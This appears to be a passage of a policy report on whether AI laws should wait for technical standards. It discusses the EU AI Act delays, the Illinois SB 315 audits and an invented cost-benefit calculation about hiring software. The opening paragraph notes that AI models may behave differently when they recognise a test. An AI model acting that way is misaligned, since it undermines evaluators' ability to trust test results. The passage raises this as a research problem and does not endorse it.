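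Early boiler experts also misunderstood the machines they were trying to make safe. AI researchers are in a similar position, because they still do not know how to prevent models from behaving differently when they recognise a test. Writing today's tests into a standard or making them compulsory would not solve that problem. Somebody has to make AI systems fail in deliberate experiments, as investigators did when they blew up boilers in a quarry, and then make sure that the people who build and inspect the systems learn the results.

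The comparison is weakest for rights. Nearly everyone agrees that a boiler should not burst, but people disagree about how large a gap between women and men Merrow's software may produce, and more experience with the software will not settle that disagreement. Massachusetts could copy much of its boiler policy from engineers, but a legislature that copied a fairness limit from a standards committee would be letting the committee make a political decision.

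Harm to rights is also harder to see. The Brockton explosion caused a public outcry that years of smaller explosions had not, and Enron's collapse led to the accounting oversight board. A spectacular accident caused by an AI system could have the same effect. But a rejected job applicant may never learn that software caused the rejection. Unlike the banks that replaced stolen cards, the applicant also has no network contract through which to demand a better standard.

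## Should technical standards come before binding rules for AI?

Binding rules for AI should not generally wait for technical standards, because companies can meet many useful duties without them, such as keeping records, reporting serious incidents and telling job applicants that software scored them. The case for waiting is stronger for duties that depend on measurement, such as reaching an "appropriate" level of accuracy. Even then, waiting makes sense only if the standard will arrive soon and will settle what companies have to measure.

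### Who wants standards first, and how strictly

The strong form of the claim that standards should come first is that no legal duty should bind anyone until a standard explains how to meet it. In the weak form, the duty can begin on a fixed date, but no company should face a penalty until the authorities have published usable guidance. A few dozen pages of advice from a regulator could satisfy the weak form, while the strong form could delay a law for years.

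The strong form has supporters in both Europe and the United States. *Help Europe Lead in AI*, an open letter from the European DIGITAL SME Alliance on behalf of small technology companies, asked the European Commission not to enforce the high-risk rules until six months after all the relevant standards, guidance and regulatory sandboxes were fully operational. (A sandbox lets companies test AI under a regulator's supervision.) *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), from the US trade association NetChoice, asked legislators to delete the bill's audit requirement, or at least to delay it until a study was complete and the necessary standards and auditors existed.

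CCIA's *SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026) made much the same case to the governor of Illinois and recommended a study like Virginia's. CCIA does not insist everywhere that standards come first, since its European office asked the EU for fixed dates instead of dates that depend on standards.

DIGITALEUROPE, which represents technology companies, states in its February 2026 position paper *AI omnibus* that without standards, guidance and working authorities, "compliance is not realistically possible". Yet it accepted December 2027 and August 2028 as default deadlines, which would bind companies even if the standards were still missing. In *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards*, the German association Bitkom asked instead for a fixed 24-month pause. Business leaders quoted by Pinsent Masons Out-Law News also wanted a two-year pause, for general-purpose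 models as well as high-risk systems.

Denmark's position was close to the weak form. In comments the Council circulated in March 2026, Denmark supported definitive deadlines but wanted guidance at least six months before the rules applied. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's digital chief, had gone further. Smith quotes her as saying that the EU needed both standards and guidelines before the AI Act started to apply. The final law does not guarantee this.

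### Can a company comply with an undefined term?

NetChoice's best argument is about vague wording. It asked whether a 0.1% or 0.01% chance of catastrophe would count as "unreasonable", and how often a person must review an AI system's decisions for human oversight to be "meaningful". If the legislature has not answered these questions, a developer could pass with one auditor and fail with another.

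The EU's requirement that high-risk systems be robust raises the same problem. According to *Lost in Vagueness* (2025), a useful standard would help providers choose which disturbances to test, which measures to use and which thresholds to meet. Merrow, the invented maker of hiring software, could test whether spelling mistakes or an unusual layout change an applicant's score. But without a standard, it could instead run only the tests it expects to pass.

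But many duties contain no such terms. An auditor doesn't need a theory of robustness to check whether Larkfield, the invented AI developer, published its safety framework or ran the tests it promised. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the Illinois audits compare developers' conduct with their own published commitments, so the auditors will have criteria from the start.

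General terms are also common in law. The law firm Akerman finds several phrases in the Illinois bill ambiguous, including "meaningful human oversight", but expects a constitutional challenge on this ground to struggle, because courts tolerate more vagueness in civil laws than in criminal ones. The law could therefore survive in court and still give little guidance to an engineer at Larkfield who has to design a test next month.

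*Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) notes that the essential requirements in EU product law should be precise enough for companies and authorities to assess compliance even when no standard exists. If "appropriate" accuracy is too vague for that, legislators could clarify the wording instead of waiting for a standards committee to define it.

Even the standard may not give Merrow certainty. According to the same paper, the accuracy standard is likely to focus on procedure and leave the main value choices to the provider. Merrow might have to document why it tolerates one wrongful rejection in every ten, but it would still choose that rate. A company that waited years for the standard would have a better template for explaining its reasoning, but would still be about as unsure whether a regulator would accept it.

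DIGITALEUROPE's paper also contains a counterexample to its own claim. In a footnote, DIGITALEUROPE acknowledges that developers of general-purpose AI models already have legal duties without harmonised standards. Some companies, mostly large ones, can evidently comply without standards.

Small companies have a better complaint. The European DIGITAL SME Alliance calls harmonised standards "the only clear path" for them, and warns that without standards they must guess how to comply or freeze their work. Vera Lúcia Raposo agrees in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that uncertainty favours companies with plenty of lawyers, money and time. But postponing a duty for everyone is a poorly targeted way to help small firms, because it also excuses large companies that could comply now. Free advice, model documents and lower fines for honest mistakes would help small firms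 more directly.

### Do early laws lock in immature methods?

AI testing is young, so a legislature that wrote today's tests into law could force companies to keep using them after better ones appear. The Consumer Technology Association, a US trade group, advised Illinois to wait and see how the laws in California and New York worked (CTA). Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the University of Pennsylvania, welcomed the Illinois bill but had a similar worry, that its modest requirements could become the long-term norm (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*).

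Legislators can reduce the risk by requiring a result without prescribing the method. They can also require regular reviews of the law, as Illinois does.

A standard can lock in immature methods too. Once following a standard brings a presumption of conformity, Merrow has a good reason to keep using the standard's test even if researchers find one that detects more discrimination. If nobody knows how to test something, a standards committee would have to guess or write about procedure instead. The immaturity of the field is therefore a weak reason to put the standard before the law, though it is a reason to pay for research and to start with simple duties.

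### Are standards quicker to revise than laws?

The International Chamber of Commerce argues in *AI governance and standards* (2025) that standards can keep up with AI because standards bodies regularly decide whether to revise, confirm or withdraw each one. Parliaments have no such routine for reviewing laws. DIGITALEUROPE points out that the AI Act took 39 months from proposal to publication, while EU laws averaged about 20 months between 2019 and 2024.

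European standards have been slower, taking about six years on average. The cement industry has waited more than a decade for one of its standards to be revised, according to Smith. By contrast, the EU changed the AI Act's dates less than eight months after the Commission proposed doing so. Changing a date is much easier than agreeing on a test, so this comparison favours legislation, but it is still hard to argue that standards committees are faster. A regulator's guidelines would probably be quicker than either legislation or standards, because officials can change them without a parliamentary vote or a consensus among dozens of experts.

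### Trade

The ICC also argues that international standards help systems work together and make countries' rules more consistent. If Germany, Canada and Japan all accepted the same test of hiring software, Merrow could pay for it once.

Laws shared across jurisdictions can do this as well. The AI Act gives 27 countries one set of requirements. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has said the company's policy work now aims at a series of similar state laws, according to Akerman, and both OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois bill. These companies evidently think legislation can produce uniform rules. The American Innovators Network, a coalition of AI start-ups, objected to the audit requirement partly because it departed from the laws in California and New York, which suggests the coalition also cares about uniformity.

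Standards would do less for trade if each country set its own limits. Merrow could use one internationally agreed method to calculate its impact ratio, and the result could still pass in one country and fail in another. Raposo adds that the AI Act's standards must serve fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so a standard that works in one may be nearly meaningless in another. Trade is a good reason for lawmakers to borrow from international standards where suitable ones exist, but they need not leave people unprotected until all the standards are finished.

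### Why consumer groups reject waiting

ANEC, which represents consumers in European standard-setting, opposed the EU's delay before the Commission formally proposed it. ANEC (2025) argued that harmonised standards are voluntary tools and therefore "not a precondition for legal obligations". It said that companies often work under rules whose standards are still changing, and that they could already act on the AI Act's principles and duties.

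ANEC is right about the law for most listed uses, including hiring. A "voluntary" standard matters much more for face recognition, because a company cannot assess its own system without one. This difference justifies special treatment for face recognition, but not a delay for hiring software.

Another objection to waiting is that few people will finish or adopt a standard unless a legal deadline is approaching. DIGITALEUROPE provides some evidence for this, saying that work on the AI standards could begin in earnest only after the EU had adopted the Act. If so, a legislature that insisted on standards first might have waited for work that nobody had properly started.

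A legal date is not enough to get standards finished on time, since Europe's standards committee missed its deadlines while the AI Act still had fixed dates. A legal date is also not always necessary, since the card companies produced their security standard without one.

Postponing a law may also delay other work. Henning (2026), in *EU’s high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*, reports that the EU's public register of high-risk systems will not open until the second half of 2027. This is only one example, and the register might have been late anyway.

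Some consumer groups go further and blame the companies. BEUC's *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) repeats a charge by civil society groups that the industry actors who asked for a pause were also mainly responsible for the late standards. BEUC, a federation of consumer organisations, does not document who delayed which draft. ANEC, which takes part in the drafting, reports "obfuscation" but also a lack of understanding and inefficient management. Smith attributes the delay to the difficulty of the task. Nobody has shown that companies stalled on purpose, but a law that waits for a committee gives any member who wants the law to start late a reason to stall, and legislatures should not create that incentive.

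BEUC argues that the delay leaves consumers exposed for longer and often unable to recognise when AI has made a decision about them. It was one of 43 associations that opposed a pause in July 2025, according to Agence Europe's *EDRi, BEUC and over 40 associations urge European Commission not to simplify*.

Supporters of waiting can answer that Europe's laws on discrimination and data protection still apply, and that a duty does not protect people if nobody understands it. NetChoice says that audits against undefined requirements would be "theater". The existing laws are a real safeguard, but an applicant who does not know that software rejected her is unlikely to use them. Whether waiting is worthwhile depends largely on whether a vague duty protects anyone, which is a factual question.

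### Who should decide questions of rights?

A standards committee may have to make political choices. Suppose one proposed standard requires hiring software to select women and men at equal rates, and another requires it to misjudge them equally often. Software can meet one standard and fail the other, so the committee would have to choose between them.

The Ada Lovelace Institute argues that the AI Act effectively delegates such decisions to standards bodies, although the Commission described harmonised standards as precise technical solutions. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* reports research by Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw, who warn that well-resourced companies can shape standards to suit their commercial interests and so weaken the protection of other people's rights.

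The European Ombudsman found that standards undergo meaningful review before the Commission approves them, though she also asked for more openness. More basically, if no standard exists, Merrow will choose its own definition of fairness. A committee that includes ANEC at least has a consumer representative who can object, which Merrow's management meeting probably does not.

That is a good defence of having standards, but it doesn't show that they should come first. If the committee finishes before the legislature acts, its definitions may become the starting point for the law, and politicians will find it awkward to reopen a document that hundreds of companies already follow. It would be better for legislators to decide which inequalities are unacceptable and for the committee to work out how to measure them.

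Yeung and Shaw propose that the Commission take charge of the most disputed digital subjects and issue common specifications. Commission officials answer to elected politicians more directly than a private committee does, but companies can lobby officials too, and the Commission would need to show whom it had consulted.

### When waiting pays: an invented calculation

Waiting for a standard saves money if companies would otherwise build their own tests and have to change them when the standard is published. It also avoids some mistakes. But it gives up whatever protection the law would have provided in the meantime.

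Suppose a country has 200 companies that sell hiring software, and its legislature is considering requiring them to prevent wrongful rejections. A technical standard will be ready in one year. If the requirement takes effect now, each company will later spend €75,000 changing its tests to fit the standard, or €15 million in total. Without a standard, regulators and companies will also make errors, such as taking sound products off the market, that cost €3 million that year. Waiting for the standard would therefore save €18 million.

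Even without a standard, the law would spare 5,500 applicants a year from a wrongful rejection that costs each of them €4,000, a benefit of €22 million. Companies would spend €10 million a year on compliance, leaving a net benefit of €12 million. This excludes their first set of tests, which they have to pay for whether the standard or the law comes first. Waiting would save €18 million and give up €12 million, so on these figures the country should wait.

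If the standard takes two years, waiting for it costs more than it saves. Waiting still avoids the one-time €15 million cost of changing companies' tests, along with €6 million in costs from two years of errors. But this €21 million saving is less than the €24 million that waiting gives up. Waiting breaks even if the standard takes 20 months.

The answer can also change if the law speeds up the standard. Suppose the committee finishes in 12 months if the law already binds companies, but in 18 months if it does not. Once the standard exists, the law works better and spares 7,500 people a year, for a net benefit of €20 million a year. A country that waits for the standard gives up €12 million in the first year and another €10 million in the next six months, when it could have had both the law and the standard.

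| | Standard takes 1 year either way | Standard takes 2 years either way | Standard takes 12 months with the law, 18 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rework saved by waiting | €15 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| Errors avoided by waiting | €3 million | €6 million | €3 million |
| Net protection given up | €12 million | €24 million | €22 million |
| Result of waiting | Gains €6 million | Loses €3 million | Loses €4 million |

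If the committee had needed 18 months in either case, waiting would still have been slightly better, by €1.5 million. The law's effect on how long the committee takes is enough to reverse the result.

The companies' costs could be much higher than in this example. An industry letter published by DIGITALEUROPE (2026) cites Commission analysis that a small or medium-sized company with a high-risk system could face up to €319,000 in initial costs and up to €150,000 a year afterwards. If all 200 companies had running costs of €150,000, they would spend €30 million a year, which equals the law's entire benefit even with a standard in place. The country would then have no economic reason to adopt the law, either before or after a standard.

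The early law could also be much less effective. If it were so vague that it spared only 2,500 people a year, its benefits would just cover its running costs, and waiting for the standard would be better no matter how long it took. New York City's experience makes this a serious possibility, though weak enforcement was a bigger problem there than the lack of a standard.

Whether to wait for standards therefore depends most on how much harm an imperfect early law would prevent, and governments rarely have an estimate of this. The EU seems to have had none when it postponed its rules.

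A sum like this also gives equal weight to a euro that a software company saves and a euro that a rejected applicant loses. Someone who regards equal treatment as a right could reasonably reject that trade-off even where waiting saves more than it loses.

### Starting the duties when the standard appears

Florian Ostmann of the London School of Economics, in IAPP's *The interplay between AI standards, regulations*, describes standards as a complement to regulation that can do some things regulation cannot. Lawmakers have several options between binding everyone immediately and waiting indefinitely for standards. These options differ mainly in who bears the burden when standards are late.

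A publication trigger starts the legal duty a set time after the standard appears. It would spare companies most of the rework and, if the standard is clear, the problem of undefined terms. But it protects nobody until the duty starts, and delays in drafting the standard postpone that duty.

The European DIGITAL SME Alliance's version would be especially slow because the whole law could not begin until the last relevant standard was ready, and the alliance counted 45 of them. If each had a 95% chance of being on time, and the delays were unrelated, the chance that all 45 would be on time is only about 10%. The real figure could be higher because one cause can delay many standards at once.

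The Commission's original proposal limited this problem by setting final dates that would apply whether or not the standards were ready. DIGITALEUROPE called the link to standards "conceptually sound" but disliked having key dates depend on a Commission decision. It also said companies typically need at least 12 months after the Commission cites a standard, while the proposal gave some of them six. BEUC wanted any extension to be unconditional, strictly limited in time and non-renewable.

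A legislature that wants a trigger could set a separate one for each duty. The record-keeping duty could begin a year after the record-keeping standard is published, even if the committee is still debating bias. A final date for all the duties to take effect would remove most of the incentive to delay the standards.

### A fixed date with guidance as a fallback

The EU eventually chose fixed dates, which stop a committee from delaying the law but leave companies with the risk that standards will be late. The European Parliament and Council only partly deal with this risk by setting deadlines for some of the Commission's guidance. Guidelines for AI in regulated products are due by 1 August 2027, a year before the rules for those products begin. Guidance on how providers should monitor their systems after sale, with a voluntary template, is due by 2 September 2027, only three months before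 the rules for hiring and other listed uses begin. Denmark wanted six months' notice for guidance.

Late or vague guidance would leave Merrow in the position that NetChoice and DIGITALEUROPE complain about. One solution is to protect companies that follow official guidance in good faith from fines, but not from orders to fix their products. The same protection could apply to a company that documented a reasonable method when the authorities had published no relevant guidance. Applicants would still benefit from the duty, and companies would not be fined because the government was late. This seems the best way to address the weak form of the claim, although regulators would have to watch for companies that call any convenient method reasonable.

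Guidance addresses the concern about rights only if legislators have already set the limits or the officials who write it are open about their choices. It could also make the rules harder to follow if it just adds more documents. The Good Lobby (2026), a campaign group, points out that people affected by AI may struggle to challenge a system whose rules only well-resourced organisations can navigate. A short list of worked examples would be more useful to a rejected applicant, and probably to Merrow, than another long set of principles.

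### Reporting duties first

A government could begin with duties to disclose facts and wait to set limits on performance until methods improve. BEUC wanted the EU to keep the original date for labels on high-risk and AI-generated content and for people's right to an explanation of AI-based decisions, even if other duties had to wait. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act also put the duty to report security flaws first, more than a year before its main duties.

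This solves much of the problem of undefined terms, because Merrow knows whether it uses AI and whether a customer has reported a serious fault. It also avoids locking in an immature test. The reports could show a standards committee which failures are common, and would help applicants discover that they have grounds for a complaint under existing law.

Some disclosure duties need technical preparation. DIGITALEUROPE objected that companies could not reliably label AI-generated content until marking tools and official guidance were available, and asked for a 12-month grace period. The EU gave four months to providers whose systems were already on the market. Lawmakers should therefore start by requiring companies to disclose facts they can report from existing records.

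Reporting does not reduce the harm unless somebody acts on the reports. Merrow could truthfully disclose that its software rejects far more women than men and keep selling it, as New York City's law allows. A reporting law should set a date for deciding on limits, or it may become the permanent low baseline that Iwry fears.

### Rules for auditors before rules for systems

CCIA wanted Illinois to establish, before requiring audits, whether credible auditors exist, what standards they would apply, how to keep their work consistent and accountable, and whether the state should license them. California has started with some of these questions by writing rules for auditors without requiring AI developers to hire them.

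Setting standards before binding rules would make unqualified auditors less common. It would not determine how safe Larkfield's model must be, and it would not help people whom AI systems harm in the meantime. The Consumer Technology Association told Illinois that too few qualified auditors exist, but firms have little reason to train more until someone has to buy audits.

Illinois legislators worked on the rules for audits and the duty to undergo them at the same time. On 13 May 2026, Senate Republican leader John Curran complained that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from being an auditor. By the following week, Schweikert reports, amendments had specified who may conduct an audit and what it should include, and had moved the start from 2027 to 2028. TechNet, a group of technology executives, still objected that without national standards, auditors would have to make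 "highly subjective determinations".

Representative Daniel Didech, the bill's House sponsor, replied that an audit industry was already developing and included large international accounting firms. He may be too optimistic about how many of these firms can assess a frontier model, but the state can use the time before 2028 to publish minimum qualifications and a common report format. If too few auditors qualify by then, Illinois could let developers submit a narrower first audit that lists the areas no auditor was competent to check.
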